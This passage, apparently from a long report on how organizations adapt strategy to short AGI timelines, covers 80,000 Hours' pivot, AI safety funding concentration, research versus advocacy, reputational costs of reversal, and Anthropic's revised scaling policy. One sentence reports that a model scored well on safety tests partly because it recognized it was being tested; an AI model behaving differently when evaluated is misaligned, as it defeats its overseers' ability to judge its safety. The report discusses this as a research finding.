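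80,000 Hours explained its reasons in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It thought AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, before governments and companies had settled the laws and norms that would govern it. It also thought it was well placed to bring more people into the work while they could still influence those rules. It acknowledged that this was a bet, and that people might reject it because they had different timelines or preferred a multi-cause organization whatever the timelines.

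80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and many of its staff already considered them the top priority. The nine years before the pivot could be described as inertia, but the organization also had reasons to cover other problems. A reader who comes for advice on pandemics may later decide to work on AI, and in 2016 the organization did not expect AGI so soon. 80,000 Hours credited the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good, with pressing it to ask whether its plans fitted its beliefs about when AGI might arrive.

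The organization decided what to keep by asking what each activity would displace. Listing a job outside AI barely slows the search for AI jobs, so the job board would keep listing such roles, but with a higher bar for including them. Writing an article on another cause takes time from writing about AGI, so the organization would probably publish no new ones for the foreseeable future. Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, but its podcast had covered a variety of subjects and would have to change more. Old articles would stay online, though less prominently. Other causes still counted if they were relevant to AI, and the test for new work was "How much does this work help make AI go better?"

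80,000 Hours also went ahead with publishing its general career guide as a book, because the text was nearly ready and it had a publisher. This decision, unlike the choice to finish the radar-proof plane, was sound because the remaining cost was small and the organization expected the book to widen its reach.

The legal change came at almost the same time but had another cause. 80,000 Hours had been part of a charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation, and had announced in December 2023 that it would leave. According to 80,000 Hours (2025), it completed the separation on April 1, 2025, by forming two British organizations, each with its own board. One is a charity, which funds only work that the Charity Commission considers clearly charitable. The other is a nonprofit company that isn't a registered charity. It can do other work, such as advising someone who is considering a job at a for-profit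 company, but it receives donations much less tax-efficiently. The AGI focus makes the nonprofit company more useful, because many of the jobs that bear on AGI are at for-profit AI companies.

### The reaction

Some users objected that 80,000 Hours was giving up a service that nobody could quickly replace. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found the new direction valuable and even exciting, but wanted the organization to launch it under another name and keep at least a lean version of the old service. The old service had thirteen years of refinement, a high search ranking and its community's trust, which a new project could not match in a few years. The commenter added that if AGI is five years away, the world needs people who have spent their careers on nuclear and biological risks to do their best work now, even if they doubt the timelines.

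80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate site and might still create one, but that the main question was how to use its existing staff and website. It wanted to be honest about how urgent it thought AI was, which the website did not reflect. Keeping the broad approach might also fail to reach new audiences who cared about AI. The organization agreed that work on nuclear and biological risks remained important, and thought that people in those fields would benefit from knowing how short AI timelines could affect that work.

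Other objections were about the lack of notice. One young reader, who had moved from clinical medicine to biosecurity after finding 80,000 Hours' list of problems, did not firmly object to the change but was uneasy that it came without warning or consultation. With some notice, other career services could have prepared to fill the gap, and the many introductory courses that embed the organization's pages could have checked their links. The reader also feared that newcomers would feel pushed into AI, and worried about which organization might change next. Another forum user answered that a warning would have reduced the shock but changed little else, and that consulting a whole community takes time an organization may not have. A third preferred the blunt announcement because they thought the community's institutions had favored AI for years without saying so. The young reader was partly persuaded.

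80,000 Hours could have given a few months' notice with little disruption, since it could have started the new work in the meantime. The benefit is less certain, but even a short warning would have helped people who were about to run a course or apply for advice.

A deeper disagreement was about what the organization's mission had been. 80,000 Hours says its values have not changed, because it still aims to do the most good through people's careers and has concluded that AI is now the best way. One critic saw comparing causes as the core of its work, and thought the organization was in effect declaring the comparison finished. The pivot fits a mission defined by the outcome of doing the most good, but abandons one defined by the method of comparing causes. The first definition is closer to the organization's own description, though users who valued the comparison weren't misreading a service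 that had offered it for years.

### The date on the website and the way back

The forum version of the announcement still says that AGI is plausible "by 2030", while the 80,000 Hours website says "within the next decade". According to a footnote on the website, the page used the earlier wording through January 2026. 80,000 Hours still considers AGI by 2030 plausible, but it now thinks arrival between 2030 and 2035 is more likely, and it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. The revision came after many forecasters lengthened their timelines in late 2025.

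The later date does not obviously weaken the case for the pivot. A career service takes years to have an effect, because someone who reads an article has to retrain, find a job and become good at it. Few of the people who changed course in 2025 will have had time to do much if AGI comes in 2027, but most will if it comes in 2033.

One forum user proposed that 80,000 Hours commit publicly to return to a broader focus if its timelines proved wrong, for example if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or if models had not reached a stated benchmark by 2030. This would reassure people who work on other causes that the change was reversible. The organization had already said that its threshold for changing its approach would be fairly high and that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but its announcement listed none.

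A promise tied to forecasts might have come under pressure in the winter of 2025, but forecasts shortened again within months. Benchmark scores and investment are steadier triggers and easier for outsiders to check. But any such promise gets harder to keep each year, because the organization hires people who came for the AI work and loses touch with experts on other causes. A return in 2030 would be a second pivot that again required retraining and disappointed users.

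80,000 Hours reported in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that people had already spent more than twice as many hours with its content in 2025 as in all of 2024, mostly because of its new video program. From 2022 to 2024, engagement had risen 30% while the number of staff rose 53%, and a reader calculated that the cost per hour of engagement had gone from $14.90 to $18.00. But the organization had changed its format as well as its subject, and videos on other causes might also have drawn a large audience. Viewing hours also don't measure career changes. A better measure would be the number of people who took up useful work on AI and would not otherwise have done so, minus whatever other causes lost when 80,000 Hours stopped writing about them.

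## Donors, grants and the funders' own habits

A donor who objects to an organization's change of direction can stop paying. The invented institute depends on a two-year grant from one foundation. Its director wrote the proposal nine months before the money arrived and listed what the staff would build in each half-year, because the foundation wanted to know what it was paying for. The grant agreement limits most of the money to that work. Each year the director sends a report, and a program officer, the foundation employee who recommends and oversees grants, checks it against the proposal. Renewal depends largely on how well the two match.

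Staff can keep following a plan after its forecast is out of date, even if no one is biased. In the last month of the grant, they are still doing what the director wrote down 33 months earlier. That delay hardly matters if AGI is fifteen years away, but it is more than two-thirds of a four-year timeline. The annual report adds to the problem, because a director who did the promised work on schedule has an easier report to write than one who dropped it for something better.

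### How much of a budget can move

The institute spends $1.5 million a year, so the grant is worth $3 million. Suppose 70% of it is restricted funding, which pays only for the original program, and 30% is general support, which the institute may spend on any of its work. The institute also holds nine months of spending in reserve, or $1.125 million. It spends $12,500 a month on each of its ten people, including a share of computing costs. When the staff's timelines shorten, one year of the grant remains.

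The general support covers three people, who could start testing released models immediately. The institute would have to pay anyone else from its reserve and leave the corresponding restricted money unspent.

| People who switch now | Cost to the reserve over the year | Reserve when the grant ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing | 9 months |
| 6 | $450,000 | 5.4 months |
| 10 | $1.05 million | 0.6 months |

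If only three switch, the other seven spend one of the remaining four years on a program they no longer expect to finish in time. If all ten switch, the institute has about two and a half weeks of funding left when the grant ends. It also has to win its next grant based on its first months of work in an unfamiliar subject, when the pivot penalty is probably largest.

The director could email the foundation to ask it to lift the restriction, and a program officer who accepts the new forecast may well agree. But asking would reveal that the program now looks weak, shortly before the officer decides on renewal. A director who fears the answer may never ask, so the restriction stays in place even though nobody has tried to enforce it.

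### Dependence on one funder

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik gave a general account of such situations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). According to their resource dependence theory, organizations respond to the demands of whoever controls what they need to survive. That influence is strongest when the resource is essential, the supplier can decide who gets it and how they use it, and there are few other suppliers. A single grant that covers the institute's whole budget meets all these conditions. The theory also predicts that organizations will try to reduce their dependence, for instance by finding more suppliers or building reserves like those that let MIRI change course slowly.

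General support leaves more of the decisions with the grantee, but it is scarce. Counts of American foundations' grants have usually put it at about a fifth to a quarter of the money. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which surveys foundations' grantees, reported in *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (2020) that only about one grantee in eight had received general support for more than a year. Most foundation leaders thought such grants were good for grantees and seemed to face no serious obstacle to making more, but they had not made it a priority. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for AI safety grants. Restrictions do have a purpose, since a donor who gave money for interpretability can fairly object if it pays for lobbying.

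AI safety groups have few funders. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one program officer's uncertain judgment can nearly determine whether a grantee survives. Its author has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Asking this does little harm if the program officer knows more than the staff about where AI is heading, but if the officer is a year behind, the group will be too.

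Coefficient Giving has acknowledged much of this, and wrote that other funders could correct its blind spots. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source. If a group will take at most half of its budget from Coefficient Giving's main donor, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another from that donor. A group that can't raise enough elsewhere stays smaller than its largest supporter would like.

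### Why funders can be slow too

A foundation should be able to change direction faster than a laboratory because money needs no retraining, but its program officers do need it. An officer who has spent five years on interpretability knows which proposals are sound and whose references to trust, but would be a beginner at judging a lobbying campaign. A published strategy also slows change, because applicants spend months shaping projects to fit it. An officer who persuaded a researcher to leave a university and found a group will be reluctant to end the grant two years later, partly out of loyalty and partly because other grantees are watching. Even a foundation that wants different work may struggle to find people to do it, since Myers found that scientists seldom answer calls for proposals far from their own subject.

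*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (2024) listed work that the field's largest funder had stopped supporting or could not support. The funder was probably giving too little to technical safety nonprofits, partly because it had struggled to hire people to work on that area. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organization. Most agent foundations work did not meet the funder's bar, which may help explain why Abram Demski was still looking for money after leaving MIRI.

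The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a rough idea of how concentrated funding is. Many of its figures are guesses from public information, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
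| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

When the smaller funders on the list are included, Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding falls from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. If Coefficient Giving takes an extra year to act on a new forecast, more than half of the field's money is a year late. Smaller funders who rely on its judgment may be late as well, so its influence is probably larger than its share.

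Coefficient Giving also depends on a main donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, about a fifth of its total giving of roughly $1 billion. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), wrote that Good Ventures was approaching the rate of spending its founders needed to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. Such a schedule also implies a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A foundation that means to spend $9 billion evenly over thirty years will have spent $1.2 billion after four, and if AGI arrives then, the other $7.8 billion comes too late to influence how it is built.

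### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has greatly sped up its grantmaking. In 2016 it thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, according to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone.

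The head of grantmaking attributed the urgency partly to shorter timelines, after rapid progress in AI, especially in coding, and fast revenue growth at AI companies. The other reason was that a wave of new donations might be coming. Groups need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. Groups that have already grown can also use the later money better.

Coefficient Giving also changed how it decides. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for his institute, which will draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The invented institute waited nine months. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. They include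 its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

Spending more and deciding faster is a sensible response to shorter timelines, but a funder could multiply its budget by six without changing its strategy if it kept paying for the same mix of work. Coefficient Giving set up a team in 2025 to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. The head of grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long. That is reasonable for someone who remains uncertain, but a funder reluctant to drop anything would say the same. A breakdown of the $1 billion by when each grant should produce results would help distinguish these explanations, but the announcement does not include one.

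The size and length of the new grants also affect inertia. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, $68 million over three. Long grants free a group from constant fundraising and, if the terms are loose, leave it room to change its mind. They also commit the funder, since a three-year grant made in 2026 runs into 2029 even if the funder's forecast changes.

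Coefficient Giving staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that shorter timelines led them to spend more effort designing projects and recruiting people to run them, because nobody was applying to fill some important gaps. This takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications, so they closed an open call for proposals. If the staff have judged the gaps correctly, the field gets what it lacks sooner. But people with ideas the staff have not thought of now have one less way to reach them, so Coefficient Giving depends somewhat more on its own judgment while asking others to correct it.

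Other programs have changed their subject or are closing. Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million in 2026 for work on how advances in AI will affect health and wellbeing, mainly in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The Long-Term Future Fund, which has made small grants since 2017, is closing and will pass some of its remaining money to a new AI fund. Its managers explain in *Closing the LTFF* that few others funded AI safety when it began, whereas several larger programs now do. Unlike the March of Dimes, the fund is closing now that others can do its work.

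### Research or advocacy

Much of the debate over what to fund concerns advocacy. In a report that the research organization Rethink Priorities commissioned, Michael Dickens argued that some AI policies already look good enough to promote, so the field should spend less on finding better ones and more on getting those passed. Ideally, in his view, experts would study how to govern AI for ten to twenty years, reach a consensus and then campaign for it, but with short timelines AGI would probably arrive before the campaign.

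Dickens is also more hopeful about politics than about technical research. Alignment looks far from solved, but the public supports regulation, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most advanced AI models, before the governor vetoed it. By quick estimates in the report's summary, work to put safety ideas into practice receives less than a tenth as much money as research.

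The summary describes a review of 34 areas and 77 organizations, but Dickens explains that, to save time, the review covered only two areas in depth, advocacy on existential risk and making advanced AI go well for animals. The conclusion therefore rests on a narrower comparison than the summary suggests. Dickens chose advocacy beforehand, largely because it seemed neglected, and did not investigate alignment research. Dickens also has no background in policy. The report is a good source of arguments for advocacy and of projects to fund, but it doesn't establish that the best advocacy project is better than the best research project.

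Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn profiles that AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate. If research and advocacy matter equally, and the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already doing the same work, the next advocate adds about three times as much as the next researcher. On these assumptions about added value, a funder who defends the present split must believe that research matters about three times as much, or that advocacy has some extra drawback.

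In 2026 the head of a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk went further and argued that the current bottleneck is political will, not research. Companies don't fully apply the safety measures they already know about, so making those measures compulsory will help more than inventing new ones. Officials rarely act on an argument until several independent groups have repeated it, so funders make a mistake when they reject a new advocacy group for duplicating an existing one. AI may also soon do much of the research, but it will not build consensus among people.

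The think tank's head acknowledged a stake in this conclusion, and some of the evidence offered for it counts against it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard as it does today, and much lower under a strong international agreement. The difference shows how valuable political will would be, but a funder needs to know how much of it a million dollars would buy. The same essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best methods of persuasion researchers have tested, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. This is a reason to repeat the message, as the essay argues, but also to expect each gain to be expensive.

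Research still matters because it keeps finding risks that nobody had thought to legislate against. Interpretability researchers showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on Anthropic's safety tests partly because it recognized that it was being tested. A law written earlier might have accepted that result as proof of safety. The think tank's head agreed that research finds unknown problems and did not want it to stop. The disagreement is about where the next grant should go, which probably depends on the risk. Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders needs legislators' votes more than further research, but nobody yet knows what a law against hidden goals in AI models should require.

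Failed research usually just wastes money, but advocacy can also do harm. Anton Leicht's 2025 *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* argued that the successes of 2023 came from being the first to explain AI to politicians who knew they needed help. By 2025 politicians thought they understood it, and many associated AI safety with the previous administration's regulation. Leicht warned against "poisoned wins" such as broad state laws, because opponents would blame the safety movement for every unpopular clause, making the next campaign harder. Renaming safety as security would not help unless advocates also gave up some of their demands.

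Dickens replies that advocates must accept this risk at some point, and that waiting makes sense only if later advocacy is less likely to backfire. In an earlier review, Dickens found that peaceful protests tend to raise public support. Dickens reasons, without direct evidence, that milder methods should be even safer. With four years left, the case for waiting is weak unless a better moment is likely within a year or two. But Dickens also believes that much past advocacy on AI risk did backfire, because telling people that AI would be important encouraged them to build it. A funder that supports most of the field has more reason to worry, since a clumsy campaign can damage its other grantees.

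### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy is the main example in this dispute. It tried to persuade the US Congress to require private audits of the most advanced AI, backed by a small government office with the power to block releases. Four volunteers started it in June 2023, and it reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, counted 406 meetings with congressional staff in under two years. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of the bills passed.

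In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding each new employee but one hour raising that person's salary. In 2025 the center's income fell by more than half. By May it was spending $133,000 a month and had $150,000 left, enough for about five weeks. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others had turned it down. Green-Lowe reported that none offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the center was not worth funding. The center closed later that year.

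Green-Lowe blames funders who undervalue advocacy and cannot judge it well. A former employee largely agrees but, after hearing from several people who knew the funders, later gave more weight to the center's own mistakes. The center had hired too quickly and put people in unsuitable jobs, and two founding members left early amid disagreement about its direction. The former employee also counted publicly listed grants and estimated that under 3% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, though funders may not publish their political grants. Other reasons for a low figure are that gifts to a lobbying organization like the center are not tax-deductible and that many foundations avoid them.

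The case is poor evidence of inertia among funders, who backed a new group generously and then dropped it within a year. Loyalty to existing grantees would have kept the group going. The case does show how vulnerable a group is when donors rely on one another's judgment. If most of the eight refusals were based on the same two or three people's opinions, they give an outsider little more information than one refusal would.

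The center's plan also complicates the claim that advocacy suits short timelines. Green-Lowe wrote that its mission would probably take longer than most projects the community funds, and that Congress might do nothing for years. The center planned to have a bill and trusted contacts ready in case a mass movement or a disaster made Congress act. If neither came within four years, the work would have achieved little, just like an unfinished research program. Some advocacy produces results quickly, such as edits to a bill that must pass this year, so a funder with short timelines should choose projects by how soon they could produce results, whether they are advocacy or research.

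### Money from AI company shares

Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 could change who makes these funding decisions. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company plans to put another 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. If the founders gave 1% of their pledge to AI safety each year, they would give about $1.1 billion annually, more than Coefficient Giving expects to spend on it in 2026.

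The money may come late or not at all. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders' pledges are not legally binding. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges at $37.8 billion. They tripled on paper over the next eight months and could shrink as quickly. Much of the money will also go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. A safety group that hires now in expectation of this money is taking a risk, part of which Coefficient Giving is bearing for the field through its early grants.

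Thousands of new donors should make a single program officer matter less to a group that wants to change direction, but only if the donors decide for themselves. Busy employees are likely to turn to advisers, and Transformer expects Coefficient Giving and Longview to be among the main ones. In that case, the same few people would still choose the field's grants.

The new donors also have a stake in the companies their grantees examine. An employee with $10 million in shares, all meant for charity, loses $1 million of future donations if a strict new law cuts the share price by 10%. Even an unselfish donor therefore has a reason to hope that the law is unnecessary. Transformer expects little of this money to reach groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI and MIRI, and more to reach evaluators and alignment researchers. But Moskovitz, an existing donor who invested early in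 Anthropic, gave MIRI $10 million in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, funds efforts to restrict AI.

Evaluators are in the most awkward position. Anthropic's revised scaling policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review it. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI does accept money from AI companies, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from AI company employees. An evaluator that refuses such gifts must rely on the older funders, who are not entirely separate from Anthropic either. Pollard reports that Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 so that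 they would not profit from it personally.

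## The reputational cost of saying an earlier strategy was wrong

Before donors pay for a new strategy, they usually want to know what was wrong with the old one. The director of the invented institute would have to tell them that the eight-year program is no longer the best use of their money, though the institute described it that way a year ago. That would embarrass the director and the board members who chose the program, and hurt people outside the institute who have made plans around it. For example, a safety team at an AI company may have put off building its own check of networks' goals because it expects to use the institute's, and a young researcher may have turned down another job to join the program next year.

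Embarrassment is a poor reason to persist, because it has no bearing on how much either program would reduce the risk. The losses of people who relied on the institute are a fair reason, since they are still to come and depend on what the institute decides. But they are often a better argument for speaking up early than for carrying on. The staff forecast only a 30% chance that the method will be ready before AGI. If the institute says nothing, the company's team will probably learn too late that it has no check. Telling the team now would let it start building one, which would help even if the institute then decides to continue.

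Admitting that an earlier strategy was wrong leaves the new one with fewer resources if the embarrassment leads donors to stop giving or good researchers to stop applying. A director therefore has reasons other than vanity to consider the group's reputation. How much weight to give it depends on how people judge leaders who change course, which psychologists have studied for more than forty years.

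### How people judge leaders who change course

In 1980, Staw and Jerry Ross had readers judge a story about an administrator whose policy had failed twice. The administrator either kept to the same policy or switched to a second and then a third, and the story ended in either success or failure. Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti, in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, summarize the result from a review that Staw published a year later. Readers thought most highly of the administrator who stayed consistent and finally succeeded, and this "hero effect" was larger than consistency and success would explain separately. Practicing managers valued consistency most and psychology students least, so people may learn this standard at work. Because the experimenters chose the ending, readers were partly rewarding luck.

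In an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), business students played administrators whose chosen policy was going badly. Those who had insecure jobs and also faced strong resistance to the policy were the most likely to put more resources into it. This suggests that the pressure to defend an earlier strategy is strongest for leaders in a similar position, such as a director whose job depends on renewing two-year grants and who had to persuade a skeptical board.

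Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, ran three preregistered experiments with a scenario much like the radar-proof plane. In the first, 429 American adults read that a chief executive either completed the inferior product or abandoned it. They rated the executive who completed it about 0.4 standard deviations higher on integrity and benevolence. The difference in rated ability was smaller and could be due to chance. They also expected the persistent executive to be funnier, which suggests that part of the effect is a general good impression that has little to do with trust.

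In the second experiment, each of 602 people received a small sum and could send any part of it to a stranger, who would get three times that amount and could return some. They sent 29% more when they had read that the stranger chose to complete the product. In the third experiment, 1,589 people made the choice about the product themselves, and those who completed it later returned 15% more money than those who stopped, so the observers' trust was partly justified. People were no more likely to complete the product when they knew that others would see their decision, which counts against the idea that persistence is a calculated display. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they apply them in private too.

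If donors behaved like these strangers, an institute that dropped its program would raise about a fifth less than one that kept it. Its expected output from testing released models would fall from 0.38V to about 0.29V, just below the 0.30V of the old program. But the sums were only a few cents, the strangers dealt with each other once, and participants judged a decision that came with no explanation, whereas a director can explain one to donors over several years. The true penalty could easily be much smaller.

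Reversing a position seems to damage a reputation more when the position was defended in moral terms. The American Psychological Association describes 15 online experiments by Tamar Kreps and colleagues, with more than 5,500 Americans, about political and business leaders who had changed their opinion. Leaders who had first taken a moral stance looked more hypocritical than those who had first given a pragmatic argument. They were not seen as more courageous or flexible, and participants thought them less effective and less worthy of support. According to Adams, who reported the work for the University of Utah, audiences believe that politicians should not break moral commitments. Safety groups face this risk because they often ask for support on the grounds that lives are at stake. A group that calls its strategy a duty will probably harm its reputation more by abandoning it than one that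 calls the same strategy its best guess.

The speed of a change may also affect how people judge it. The University of South Florida (2025) describes three studies of how leaders respond to feedback, one with 205 doctoral students and two with over 2,000 employees in all, who read action plans by real executives. Managers who changed quickly seemed less authentic than those who changed gradually, even when employees had asked for the change. These studies were about personal conduct, but if the result also applies to strategy, a group with short timelines faces a tradeoff, because changing gradually would earn more trust but use up more of the remaining time.

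People seem to be fairly forgiving of scientists who turn out to be wrong. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers for *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016). Respondents' opinions of a scientist depended more on how the scientist pursued knowledge and responded to attempts to repeat a result than on whether the result was true. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) reports that scientists overestimate how much a failed replication hurts their standing, and that admitting the error does less harm than not admitting it.

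A safety group has both audiences. Its researchers, and many of its donors, admire people who change their minds when the evidence changes. A legislator or a journalist is more likely to judge as the managers in Staw and Ross's study did. Admitting that an earlier strategy was wrong could therefore raise a group's standing among its donors and lower it among the people it hopes to persuade. This would matter more for advocacy groups than for research institutes.

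### The policy that Anthropic rewrote

The fullest public argument about admitting that an earlier approach was wrong concerns a company's policy rather than a nonprofit's strategy, but people from the nonprofit field shaped that policy. Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, developed the basic idea of a responsible scaling policy with METR in 2023, more than a year before he joined Anthropic full-time.

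Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, presenting it as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, for example, covered models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left Level 4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more. According to GovAI, the company could at first loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency. From the second version, it could do so if a competitor was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that it also pressed the US government to act.

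When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026, it explained that it had hoped the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as launch requirements and push rivals to adopt similar rules (Anthropic, 2026). It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. By the time models reached the highest levels, it expected governments to help with safeguards that no company could build alone.

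Anthropic put its Level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, including software that screens what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that now have one. But the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, and the American government had moved away from safety and toward economic competition. Anthropic also concluded that it could not meet the higher levels alone. It cited the judgment in a RAND report that protection against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

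Karnofsky now thinks several premises of the original idea were mistaken. He had imagined that a company would reach a single line of danger early enough to hold back and visibly enough to move governments, but he changed his mind after seeing how hard biological risk was to assess. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that this risk from its models was low, but nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He had also overestimated the political will to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. He had assumed that companies would push back against safeguards they could not achieve, and that people would work something out later if timelines turned out to be short and no regulation arrived. He did not expect that readers would treat the policy as a set of hard promises or that it would be so difficult to revise.

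Short timelines did arrive without the regulation. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky thought the company could not build the matching safeguards by then without pausing development, possibly for years. The old policy also gave staff a strong incentive to find that no model had crossed a higher threshold, because declaring that one had would force Anthropic to slow down alone. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he does not think staff made unreasonable calls. The bias resembles the optimism of Arkes and Blumer's investors in the radar-proof plane, but it came from a future penalty instead of past spending.

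Karnofsky started pushing for a revision in February 2025, and it took him about a year, even though he worked inside the company and the policy was his main job. A group with four-year timelines that needed as long would spend a quarter of its time getting permission to change. Karnofsky wanted the change to be hard, but not this hard. He complains that the climate around such policies makes people afraid to make mistakes or admit them, and reluctant to change what isn't working. He would like critics to ask whether a revision is good, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself.

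Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards but moves stronger protection against theft by governments into the industry recommendations. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it can miss without having to pause, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

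### The people who had relied on it

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Karnofsky in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its old promises, which he thought showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. But people had relied on those promises, and he thought that withdrawing them, even for a good reason, made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. Habryka similarly thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account.

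Much of the dispute is about how firm the promise had been. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that it did so in bold type, and called such criticism lazy. After the revision, Hubinger explained that he had meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, and that he had not promised they would never move. His words can be read that way, but a reader in 2023 could hardly have guessed that this was what he meant.

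Ruben Bloom saw a pattern in Anthropic's reassurances. In 2022 employees told Bloom not to worry because the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and after it did, the scaling policy became the new reassurance. Another critic, who posts as aysja, wrote that people had made career decisions based on the policy. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who had relied on it. He added that other projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy if only its details could change.

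He is right that specifics are scarce, and they matter because different people lost different things. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the policy can resign, but someone who muted their criticism for two years, or supported evaluation groups because they believed the tests would trigger a pause, cannot get that time back. Restoring the old wording would not make up for either loss. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, the harm came from people believing that it would, and the revision ended that belief. Their losses are a strong argument that Anthropic should have corrected the impression years earlier, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for creating it.

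His complaint about fear and the demand for accountability are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. A person who now puts less weight on Anthropic's promises is drawing an ordinary conclusion from what happened, and the company can't reasonably object. Critics would discourage honesty only if they treated an open withdrawal as harshly as a secret breach. Mowshowitz did not, but most of the news coverage probably did, since he notes that almost all of it described a company walking back its central safety promise.

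The pseudonymous poster 1a3orn remarked that the critics mostly spoke of promises and duties, while the defenders spoke of consequences. Kreps's experiments suggest that this difference harms the company. If Anthropic had called the policy a provisional plan from the start, it could have revised it with less damage to its reputation, but the policy would also have earned it less trust in 2023.

### GovAI's assessment

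GovAI's two writers were at first rather negative about the new version of Anthropic's policy, because without the promise to pause, Anthropic seemed more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A report that admits a high risk and then justifies the release will not draw attention to the danger as a pause would have. The writers became more positive after studying the policy more closely.

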